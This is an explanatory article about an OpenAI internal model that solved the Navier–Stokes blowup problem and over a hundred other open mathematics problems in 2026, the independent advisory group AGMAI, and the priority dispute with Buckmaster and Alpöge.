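# OpenAI's internal model, the open mathematical problems it solved in September 2026, and the advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study

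## What did OpenAI announce in September 2026?

On September 21, 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that one of its unreleased AI models had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics. An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has answered with a proof. The same day, nine mathematicians announced the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, or AGMAI, which advises AI companies on their dealings with mathematical research. Its members are unpaid, and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, New Jersey, hosts the group. The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on how to release the results.

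OpenAI published the news in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, a post on its website (the September announcement). It wrote that it had begun training the model on August 28, 24 days earlier. It had already credited the model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a roughly 90-year-old question about whether the smooth motion of a fluid in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's September 8 post, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), included a paper and a computer-checkable proof that it can break down. The September announcement added more than 100 other problems "across most areas of mathematics". OpenAI said that the pace had surprised its own mathematicians, and that people inside the company had begun to discuss how best to tell the field what was coming so that it could prepare.

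Much of the rest of the post concerned the Advisory Group. According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков*, an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI plans to ask the group how significant new results are and how to prepare and present them for other researchers. It also wants advice on academic standards and on the use of AI tools in research and teaching. The members may offer unsolicited advice and comment publicly on how the company is affecting mathematics. OpenAI said in the post that the group's remit does not cover how fast the company pursues its own mathematical work, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики*.

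OpenAI also referred to a protest by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Ten days earlier, they had published "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics" (the Fields medallists' statement). They argued that AI companies harm mathematics when they use its open problems as a benchmark for testing their models. OpenAI acknowledged that developing such tools requires mathematicians, and called its work with the advisory group a first step.

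AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, described the group's "current task" as helping OpenAI plan how to publish "a large number of significant results". OpenAI did not publish these results until October 6, when it put them in a public repository (the October release) on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It described the arrangements in a post, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The repository held 722 manuscripts (papers that the AI wrote) from roughly 4,000 problems the model had tried, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

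### Whose group is it?

Some readers thought the Advisory Group was a board that OpenAI had set up for itself. The headline of Сизов's article says that OpenAI is creating an advisory group. OpenAI used only the group's name as the title of its own post, which probably added to the confusion.

OpenAI wanted a board and approached several mathematicians about one. According to AGMAI, they decided "in agreement with OpenAI" to create an independent group and invite others to join. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard professor and one of the nine members, said more bluntly in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026) that the mathematicians declined the company's offer and organised on their own. "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI," Wood said, since the group intends to advise any company.

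The day after the announcement, another member, Hairer (2026), complained in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* of a "torrent of misinformation". Hairer granted that the original impetus came from OpenAI, which was responding to the Fields medallists' statement. But OpenAI had not contacted all of the members at the outset, and nobody besides the nine takes part in their conversations. The Institute for Advanced Study supplies technical and legal help. It is an independent research centre with no students, where permanent professors and visiting scholars do long-term theoretical work. Two of the nine, Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten, work there.

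### Open problems

The unit-distance problem of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős shows what an open problem can look like. The task is to place a given number of points on a sheet of paper so that as many pairs as possible lie exactly one inch apart. Erdős got a good count by placing the points in a square grid, and in 1946 he conjectured (believed but could not prove) that no other arrangement would do substantially better as the number of points grows. The conjecture stood for 80 years. In May 2026, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, an OpenAI team gave it to an internal model and asked whether Erdős was right. The model worked through hundreds of pages of logic and calculation and found a better arrangement, built from a more elaborate grid in a higher dimension.

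Erdős's conjecture was therefore false, and disproving it settled the question as firmly as a proof would have. OpenAI uses "resolved" for both proofs and disproofs. The answer for Navier–Stokes was also negative, meaning that smooth fluid motion does not always stay smooth.

Mathematicians can also make progress on a problem without solving it. On August 1, OpenAI had published ten results from an internal version of Astra, which it described as its next major model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) counted all ten problems as solved, but OpenAI's own list, in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, includes both solutions and partial progress. One result settles Connes's rigidity conjecture by disproving it. The conjecture said that certain groups (algebraic structures that describe symmetry) can be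 recovered completely from another object built out of them. Another result is a new lower bound on the amount of arithmetic needed to compute the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The bound is stronger than any proved before, but it leaves open whether the amount of arithmetic needed grows far faster. OpenAI said that none of the ten problems had seen progress on its main result for at least a decade, and that the computation behind all ten results would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices it charges for its Sol model.

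A problem's prestige depends a good deal on who has already failed to solve it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, a collection of open problems for testing AI, provides a rough scale. The mathematicians who contribute a problem estimate how many colleagues have seriously tried to solve it, and their answers range from 2–4 people to 50–100. They also guess how long the person best suited to the problem would have to work on it full time for an even chance of success, and these answers range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years.

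The seven Millennium Prize Problems, which include Navier–Stokes, are in another class. Each has carried a $1 million prize since May 24, 2000, as Willison (2026) notes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, a blog post about OpenAI's proof. But mathematicians do not value such problems mainly for the money. In the Fields medallists' statement, which Tao (2026) helped to publish in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the signatories compare important open problems to landmarks. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), a long summary by a Chinese business outlet, explains that solving one usually meant finding a new method or concept that the rest of the field could then use. Cornelißen (2026), in *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, quotes the statement's description of solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

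### From a proof to common knowledge

A mathematician who finds a proof normally writes a paper and posts it online as a preprint, which anyone can read before a journal accepts it. The author also sends the paper to a journal, whose editors ask other specialists to check it. This process, called peer review, can take a year or more for a long or difficult proof. Meanwhile, the author gives talks, where listeners may find a gap in the argument or a way to shorten it.

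Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, told 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that mathematicians customarily keep thinking about a paper after writing it, develop it further, and then give talks so that others can advance with them. According to the medallists, people then simplify a proof over years of discussion until it fits in a textbook for graduate students or even undergraduates. Some ideas take decades or centuries to become widely used tools.

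AI results fit badly into this routine. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that AI output often includes plagiarism, explains its ideas poorly and leaves much of the scientific process undocumented, and that usually no human is willing to take responsibility for it. OpenAI's staff, however, had helped to prepare the manuscripts in its August release, and the company wrote that it took responsibility for their correctness.

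Computers can take over part of the referee's work. A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI's formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Anyone who leaves a gap in a Lean proof has to fill it with the placeholder "sorry". SiliconANGLE reported that the August files contain no "sorry", which means that no step lacks a proof. People still have to check that the Lean statement matches the question mathematicians were asking.

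### Models and agents

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge number of examples to predict text. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions improve. Companies then train it further to follow instructions and reason through long problems. OpenAI calls the August 28 model internal because it runs the model for its own purposes and has not released it. Mathematicians elsewhere could read what the model had written but could not ask it questions themselves.

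An agent is a running copy of a model that works on a task by itself over many steps. It can work for hours, dropping one approach and trying another. A company can also run many agents at once. Axios' *AI is changing math* reports that an unreleased version of Claude, made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents to improve a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem. OpenAI used 10,000 agents for Navier–Stokes and had its answer after 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026).

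That effort was unusual. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results in the October release came from a single prompt to a single agent.

### Timeline, August to October 2026

- August 1: OpenAI publishes ten results from an internal version of Astra, with formal proofs in Lean.
- August 15: Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic have a breakthrough in their own work on problems related to Navier–Stokes, by Willison's account.
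- August 28: OpenAI begins to train the model behind the September results.
- September 1: OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have been solved and sets its agents to work on all the open ones.
- September 5: The agents arrive at a proof for Navier–Stokes. Putting it into Lean and checking it takes another 17 hours.
- September 8: OpenAI publishes the Navier–Stokes proof, amid a public complaint from Buckmaster about the company's conduct.
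- September 11: Twenty-five Fields medallists publish their statement.
- September 21: OpenAI announces more than 100 further solved problems, and AGMAI announces its formation.
- September 29: The Advisory Group publishes recommendations.
- October 6: OpenAI publishes the model's manuscripts and formal proofs on GitHub.

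## How did the model solve the Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, to a fluid such as water or air. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f and div u = 0.

The unknown u is the fluid's velocity, which has a size and a direction at every point and changes with time t. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid. The term ∂u/∂t is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point, and (u·∇)u is the rate at which the parcel's velocity changes because it moves to a place where the fluid flows differently.

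The terms on the right of the first equation are forces. The term ν∆u is friction inside the fluid, which evens out differences in velocity between neighbouring parcels. Here ν is the viscosity, which is high for honey and low for water. The term −∇p is the force that pushes fluid from high pressure towards low pressure, and f is any force from outside, such as gravity or a propeller. The second equation, div u = 0, means that the fluid is incompressible, so as much flows out of any region as flows in. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

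Most of the difficulty comes from the term (u·∇)u, which multiplies the velocity by its own variation from place to place. Fast, uneven flow can therefore become faster and more uneven, while viscosity smooths it out. Mathematicians wanted to know whether viscosity always prevents a flow that starts smoothly from reaching a singularity, or blowup, where the speed grows without bound in a finite time.

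*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the official description of the problem, summarises the earlier results. In two dimensions the flow always stays smooth. In three dimensions it stays smooth for at least a short time, and for ever if the initial velocity is small enough. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that a weaker kind of solution, which may have rough spots, always exists. Luis Caffarelli, Robert Kohn and Louis Nirenberg later showed that such spots cannot fill even a curve through space and time, though isolated ones remained possible.

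The answer has no immediate practical consequences, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, but real fluids are made of molecules.

### The four versions

Fefferman, a mathematician at Princeton, wrote the description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes. He asks for a proof of any one of four statements.

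| Version | Space | Outside force | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite in all directions | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever |
| B | A box that repeats in all directions | None | The same |
| C | Infinite in all directions | Allowed | Some smooth start and smooth force lead to a breakdown |
| D | A box that repeats in all directions | Allowed | The same |

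"Smooth" here means that the velocity has rates of change of every order, with no jumps or kinks. Fefferman added conditions to rule out easy answers. In infinite space, the initial velocity and the force must fade quickly far away, the force must also fade over time, and the kinetic energy must stay below a fixed limit. He offered a choice of four statements to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

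A proof of A or B would have to cover every possible starting condition, while a proof of C or D needs only one example of a breakdown.

### What OpenAI proved

OpenAI's agents proved C and D. The proof is in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, which is about 165 pages long. Its main theorem is that for every positive viscosity there is a smooth force, acting only in a bounded region and for a limited time, that makes the highest speed of a fluid initially at rest grow without bound as t approaches 1. At all times before t = 1, the fluid moves smoothly and its kinetic energy stays below a fixed limit.

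To establish C, the paper must also rule out a better-behaved flow under the same force. It shows that any smooth solution with bounded energy, the same force and the same starting flow must match the constructed flow at every moment before t = 1. Such a solution would have to be both bounded and unbounded as t approaches 1. The periodic version, D, follows because the constructed flow stays within a bounded region and so fits inside a repeating box. The result holds for any viscosity ν, because rescaling lengths, speeds and forces by √ν turns the solution for viscosity 1 into one for viscosity ν.

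### A vortex that speeds up as it shrinks

Any incompressible flow satisfies the Navier–Stokes equations for some force f. One can choose the velocity and pressure first, then calculate the f that balances the equations. It is therefore easy to construct a flow whose speed becomes infinite if f may become infinite too. Keeping f smooth is hard because enormous accelerations, pressures and frictional forces must cancel almost perfectly.

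The flow in OpenAI's paper is a vortex around a vertical axis. In the middle of its core, fluid spirals inward and leaves along the axis, upwards on one side of a thin dividing layer and downwards on the other. The fluid spins faster as it moves inward, like a skater pulling in their arms. Viscosity carries some of the spin outward, but the inflow keeps bringing more. The inflow can continue because the fluid escapes along the axis instead of piling up in the middle.

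As the singularity approaches, the core shrinks towards a single point. Its width shrinks faster than its length, so it becomes more and more slender, "like spaghetti" in OpenAI's description. The paper expresses each quantity as a power of τ, the time left before the singularity, using a fixed number h between 0 and 1/100. The last column below uses h = 1/200 as an example.

| Property of the core | Varies as | If the time left falls 10,000-fold |
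|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) | 100 times smaller |
| Height | τ^(1/2 − h) | about 95 times smaller |
| Speed around and along the axis | τ^(−1/2 − h) | about 105 times greater |
| Volume | τ^(3/2 − h) | about 955,000 times smaller |
| Kinetic energy | τ^(1/2 − 3h) | about 87 times smaller |

The core's kinetic energy is proportional to its volume times the square of its speed. The volume shrinks so quickly that the energy falls to zero even as the speed becomes infinite, so the flow stays within the energy limit.

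Viscosity has a stronger effect as the core narrows, because friction evens out differences over a short distance faster than over a long one. In this flow, the rates of friction across the core and of the inward motion both grow in proportion to 1/τ. The effect of viscosity therefore stays comparable to that of the inflow up to the singularity, but never outweighs it. Friction along the length of the core matters less as the core becomes more slender, so the proof can treat it as a small correction.

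### Keeping the force smooth

The core has to join a calmer flow outside it, but with the simple vortex, the forces do not balance in the ring-shaped region around the core (the annulus). An outside force could make up the difference only by becoming infinite at t = 1, which C does not allow.

OpenAI's proof adds small oscillating pulses that run all the way around the axis, so that the fluid itself supplies the missing force. An exponentially small push from outside starts each pulse. The pulse then grows by taking energy from the shear, the difference in velocity between neighbouring layers of the vortex.

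Inside a pulse, some fluid moves outward while circling faster than its surroundings, and some moves inward while circling more slowly. Both movements carry angular momentum outward. The extra velocity averages to zero around the ring, but the momentum transport does not. This transport acts on the rest of the vortex as an internal force. The proof adjusts the pulses so that this force cancels the part of the imbalance that would become infinite.

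The construction needs two families of pulses, because momentum around the axis and momentum along it both have to balance. The amount of momentum a pulse carries depends on the square of its strength, so it can never be negative. Much of the technical work goes into shaping the vortex so that positive amounts of the two families add up to exactly the transport required. The vortex is slightly lopsided because, if its upper and lower halves mirrored each other, the shear at the middle would be too weak to amplify the pulses there.

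The shear that amplifies a pulse also shortens its wavelength, and viscosity damps short waves more strongly, so each pulse grows and then decays. New pulses follow at ever smaller scales of space and time until the singularity.

The pulses remove only the worst of the imbalance. A repeated cycle of corrections to the waves, the average flow and the pressure reduces the rest. Each correction creates new but smaller errors. An exponent measures how fast the error vanishes near the singularity. It starts at 1/5 and rises by at least 1/10 with each cycle. After infinitely many cycles, the remaining error vanishes faster than any fixed power of the core's size. This error is the outside force near the singularity, so the force falls to zero at the point and moment where the speed becomes infinite.

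Beyond the annulus, the fluid only circles the axis, moving more slowly at greater distances, and needs no outside force. Further out, the proof gradually reduces the flow to zero, which requires some additional force that remains smooth.

Mathematicians have begun to rework the argument. Two papers explained the construction, and then in November *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, simplified the vortex and the pulses. The new proof is still more than 110 pages long.

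### Does the force matter?

Most experts usually left out the force term f, Scientific American reported, because they assumed that it made no difference to whether a fluid could blow up. Diego Córdoba, of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid, and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead used the force to approach the problem. By 2023 they had proved that a rough force can make a version of the Euler equations blow up. Tao (2026) explained on Mastodon that they add ever finer waves to a flow, and the larger motions then amplify these waves. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI to extend this approach to smooth forces for the Euler equations.

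The prize's wording plainly allows a force in C and D, and the institute's rules for the Navier–Stokes problem accept an answer in either direction. Fefferman told Quanta that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved". But Howlett wrote in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seemed eligible only through "a controversial loophole".

The objection has substance because A and C could both be true. A fluid might always stay smooth with no force acting on it, but not under a suitable force. A blowup without a force would also have proved C, since zero is a smooth force, but a blowup with a force does not show that one can happen without it. Switching off the force shortly before t = 1 would not turn OpenAI's example into an unforced one, because infinitely many pulses have yet to begin then, and the construction relies on a small push to start each one.

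The force stays bounded, however, and the fluid's own motion concentrates the energy until the speed becomes infinite. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) builds on OpenAI's solution to show that forces with this effect are dense, meaning that one lies arbitrarily close to any given force by a suitable measure of distance.

A result without a force came on November 20. According to Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to produce a proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no force, along with a formalisation in Lean. They took a different approach from OpenAI's agents, computing an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales and then using rigorous error estimates to show that an exact solution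 lies nearby. Tao called this one of the expected routes and wrote that their paper still needed work to be a professional write-up.

The result covers both infinite space and the repeating box, which makes A and B false. The formal proof takes the computed solution as given, but *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the pair had not released its data by the next day. Outsiders could therefore check what follows from the computed solution, but not yet the solution itself.

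### The run

The August 28 model had been in training for four days when OpenAI put it to work on September 1. OpenAI gave the model's agents the open Millennium problems, a few other important problems, and a set it considered easier. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups of various sizes and could message others in their group.

OpenAI gave different groups different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups got versions A and B, which require a proof that flows stay smooth, and others got C and D, so the company did not have to decide in advance which answer was correct.

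The model first solved one of the "easier" problems, which concerned the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents worked together for about 50 hours and proved that a frictionless fluid can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising of the larger problems. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution as a starting point. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available.

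The agents found the mathematics, but people continued to steer the work. They chose the targets, moved effort towards the one that looked most promising, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received such guidance and had about 10,000 agents running at once, a hundred times as many as the Euler group.

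The model took 88 hours to reach the Navier–Stokes proof. If the Euler group began at the same time as the others, only about 38 of those hours came after it succeeded. GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model, then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and checking it, which brought the total to about 105 hours.

While solving Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or nearly 800 million tokens for each page of the finished paper. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. With roughly 10,000 agents, that is about 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, or as many words as in a hundred novels. These per-agent averages are rough because agents joined along the way. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens for every message sent, so most of the output was presumably reasoning and code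 that they didn't share.

Work on all the problems used 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens. More than half of the tokens, about 170 billion, went into work other than Navier–Stokes. OpenAI reported no solution from that work except the Euler result, and none for the other five open Millennium problems. Alpöge has since proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, using an internal AI model.

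Quanta Magazine reported that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. He estimated that the proof cost at least a thousand times as much as the ten results of August 1 combined. OpenAI's post has no cost figure, which may be why *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of such systems, states that the company never gave one.

### The prize

OpenAI wrote that it does not intend to claim the $1 million prize. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018), the institute accepts no direct submissions. It considers a solution only after a refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute has published it, though it can relax this condition if experts advise that the solution is probably correct. The solution must then win general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass, so OpenAI's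 proof could not qualify before September 2028.

If the institute then decides to look at a solution in detail, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field. It can refuse a prize if it finds that a proof does not satisfactorily answer the questions in the official description, so it could consider the objection about the force even though C is one of Fefferman's four statements.

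The institute may give the prize to one person or divide it among several. It can include anyone whose earlier work was crucial to the solution, so Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story, could receive a share. No rule covers a proof by an AI system.

Three days after OpenAI's post, the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem "has apparently been settled". The institute did not name OpenAI or anyone else, and it described its process for judging solutions and assigning credit as "deliberately unhurried".

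## Why was credit for the Navier–Stokes result disputed?

Two mathematicians had already spent almost a year on closely related equations when OpenAI set its agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. Tristan Buckmaster is a fluid dynamicist at New York University, and Levent Alpöge works for OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They had used OpenAI's products for part of their research. OpenAI began its run after hearing rumours that it later linked to the pair, and it published its proof a day after they published theirs.

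### The work behind the rumours

Buckmaster and Alpöge were trying to complete a programme that Luis Martínez-Zoroa began in his 2021 doctoral dissertation under Diego Córdoba. Their method, which builds a singularity from ever finer layers of motion, had worked only with a rough force. Quanta Magazine explains that each layer needs only a smooth force, but infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. Few others worked this way, as most people looking for singularities relied on computer simulations with rigorous error estimates.

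Buckmaster says that his collaboration with Alpöge was personal and involved neither employer, and that he paid for the AI tools from his own research funds. The two used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. They progressed slowly for most of the year. On August 15 they obtained a blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations and for the Boussinesq equations, which describe fluid flow driven by temperature differences. They had checked the proof in Lean by August 22, but the AI had written it so badly that they began reworking it line by line before showing it to anyone.

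Meanwhile, Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace rumours he had heard from OpenAI employees that Anthropic had solved one Millennium problem, then two. None of the employees spreading the story could trace it to anyone outside OpenAI. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) reproduces Glazer's posts along with many others. A public prediction that Claude had solved Navier–Stokes drew 3.4 million views over a weekend, but it was wrong, because the pair had solved the Euler problem.

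On September 3, two days after OpenAI started its run, Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at the company. He wrote that the rumour was probably about him, that the work was not Anthropic's, and that he and Alpöge would soon post results they were confident in. He did not name the problem or the method. By Buckmaster's account, the mathematician replied the same day, offering computing power and asking for details so that they could avoid competing.

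### The calls on September 6

By September 6, OpenAI had a proof that it had checked in Lean. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads the company's mathematics team, texted Alpöge that an internal model had proved Navier–Stokes "with very little human input". He offered to share everything, including the prompts, and wrote that "all the academic accolades" would go to Alpöge and Buckmaster. That afternoon, Buckmaster had two calls with Bubeck and another OpenAI employee, which Alpöge did not join.

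According to Buckmaster, OpenAI proposed two arrangements. In the first, he and Alpöge would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes the next day. In the second, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had solved the problem. He says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Buckmaster declined both offers and said he would go public if OpenAI released the result as it proposed. He says the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?", which he took as a threat.

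TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports the account Bubeck posted on X. He said he was surprised to learn on the call that the pair had solved Euler, not Navier–Stokes. They then discussed making Buckmaster lead author of a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and Bubeck said that "it would be simpler if Levent was not an Anthropic employee". He thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also wanted to let the pair use OpenAI's internal model to try to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes, but did not know how to give Alpöge access to it. Bubeck apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career and said he had retracted it on the spot. He denied ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Bubeck and the team had "acted with integrity and generosity throughout".

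Buckmaster and Bubeck both describe an offer that would have put Buckmaster's name, but not Alpöge's, on the Navier–Stokes paper, and both give Alpöge's employer as the reason. Buckmaster did not say that Bubeck wanted Alpöge's name off the Euler paper. The two men disagree about the spirit of the offer and about whether Alpöge counted as an independent academic. Bubeck said he did not, because Alpöge and Buckmaster had used internal Anthropic models. *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu, November 2026) thanks Anthropic for supporting the collaboration. That leaves open whether the company supported it before September, which Buckmaster denies.

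Buckmaster wrote that the claim of very little human input proved false during the call, as Bubeck's colleagues sent him corrections. By Buckmaster's account, a whole team had worked on the problem, started the model on easier problems and used an enormous amount of computing. OpenAI's own post described much the same process two days later.

### What each side said in public

Buckmaster posted three papers and a four-page statement at 11:58 p.m. on September 7. Tao wrote that outside events had forced the pair to release the work far earlier than planned. Buckmaster called the Euler paper "AI slop" and apologised for it.

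In the statement, he alleged that OpenAI sent its first prompt only after information about the pair's work had reached the company. He said he had asked whether the model had trained on, or had access to, the pair's Codex sessions. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked again about training. He wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof, did not know whether it had used his data, and was "not accusing anyone of anything."

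OpenAI responded in its September 8 post, confirming that a rumour had prompted the run. It said that after the run finished, it had contacted the pair to offer a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. OpenAI did not mention Buckmaster's email of September 3. According to the company, neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its public release, and nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force. It also conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this "unlikely".

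OpenAI went further the next evening, telling the New York Times it was "impossible" that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months had influenced the system, even through training. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the statement.

### Who proved what first?

Much of the public argument ran together four different theorems. The table gives the earliest known proof of each.

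| Result | First proof | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Euler blowup with a smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | August 15, published September 7 |
| Euler blowup without a force | OpenAI's agents | First days of September |
| Navier–Stokes blowup with a smooth force | OpenAI's agents | September 5, published September 8 |
| Navier–Stokes blowup without a force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | Published November 20 |

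Neither side disputes the first row, and the pair have not claimed that they proved the result for Navier–Stokes with a force before OpenAI did. In September they believed they had a proof of blowup for a version with weaker friction, but they had not finished checking it in Lean.

The second row is more contentious because it depends on how to count an unfinished argument. Alpöge and colleagues write that their unpublished work on the version with weaker friction already contained much of the argument for removing the force. A force can absorb small leftover errors in a proof, so a proof without one has to eliminate them. The November paper does this by carefully choosing the fluid's initial velocity. Anthropic's models wrote the first version of that proof from the pair's earlier drafts, and the three mathematicians then rewrote it.

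Whether the methods match is a separate question from who finished first. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved Euler by totally different means from Alpöge and Buckmaster's, though its Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method. After starting to read OpenAI's proof, Alpöge wrote that it looked more like another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had not released.

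He and his co-authors made this claim precise in November. The unreleased proof and OpenAI's Euler paper both use waves that Alex Craik and William Criminale described in 1986. One starts with a simple background flow whose velocity is Dx, where x is position and D is a table of numbers that gives the rate at which velocity changes in each direction. One then adds a wave, so that the total velocity is

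u = Dx + a F(k·x).

F is the wave's shape, k gives its direction and how fine it is, and a gives its strength and the direction the fluid moves. This is an exact solution of the Euler equations if k and a follow two much simpler equations. The background flow can make the wave grow, and the wave then amplifies a finer one. Alpöge and colleagues report that the two proofs share this mechanism, including the simplified equations for a wave's growth.

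Bubeck's "totally different" fits the Euler proof that the pair published, which relies on a swirling flow around an axis, but not the second proof they say they had in reserve. The second proof's resemblance to OpenAI's is still weak evidence of copying, because Craik and Criminale's waves had been in the literature for 40 years and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Dated drafts and Lean files would show when the pair had the second proof, and the agents' logs would show how OpenAI's model arrived at the same idea.

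Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa have a strong claim to credit whichever side is right. The European Mathematical Society (2026) wrote that OpenAI's solution follows a strategy closely related to one the two had suggested with Fan Zheng. OpenAI's paper cites their work, but its announcement did not name them. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it would have been nice to do this themselves, but that he was very happy for Buckmaster.

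### Did the rumour help?

Altman said OpenAI tried the problem because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved one like it, and "we were curious if ours could do it too". The rumour gave OpenAI a reason to spend several million dollars, even though nobody had solved Navier–Stokes. Willison compared this with computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for someone to find it using agents.

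A hint about the method would have helped OpenAI much more than a hint that a solution existed. Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had received a hint about the method because it had used a smooth force. He knew of almost nobody else taking that approach, and did not think a model would find it within days from the problem statement alone. He also wrote that Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI.

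There are good reasons to doubt that the rumour revealed the method. The official problem statement includes the versions with a force, and OpenAI says it gave all four versions to its agents. Glazer later heard that the original rumour was that Claude had proved Navier–Stokes "true", meaning that the flow always stays smooth. Anyone who acted on that would have gone in the wrong direction. The Euler result that led OpenAI to concentrate on Navier–Stokes also did not involve a force.

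However, the timing is awkward for OpenAI. If its Euler group started with the others on September 1 and took about 50 hours, it finished around September 3, the day of Buckmaster's email. OpenAI then moved agents to Navier–Stokes. It attributes that decision to the Euler result, which is enough to explain it, but an email from a well-known fluid dynamicist saying that the rumour was about him could also have encouraged the move. The prompts, which OpenAI says it offered to show the pair, could reveal whether staff steered agents towards a force, but only staff messages from those days could show why they moved the agents.

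According to Dreamers' *OpenAI, Navier-Stokes, and the million-dollar question*, Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising directions if a better-funded laboratory can finish the work first. Finding a fruitful question also takes expertise, and a company can take up that question without repeating the effort.

### Are unpublished drafts safe in Codex?

OpenAI's denials are more convincing about what the agents could look up during the run than about what the model learned in training. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live access to the web. If so, the agents could not have looked up the drafts during the run. But a model can also learn material during training, and then it would not need to search for it. De-identification offers little protection here, because it removes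 the author's name from a draft but leaves the proof.

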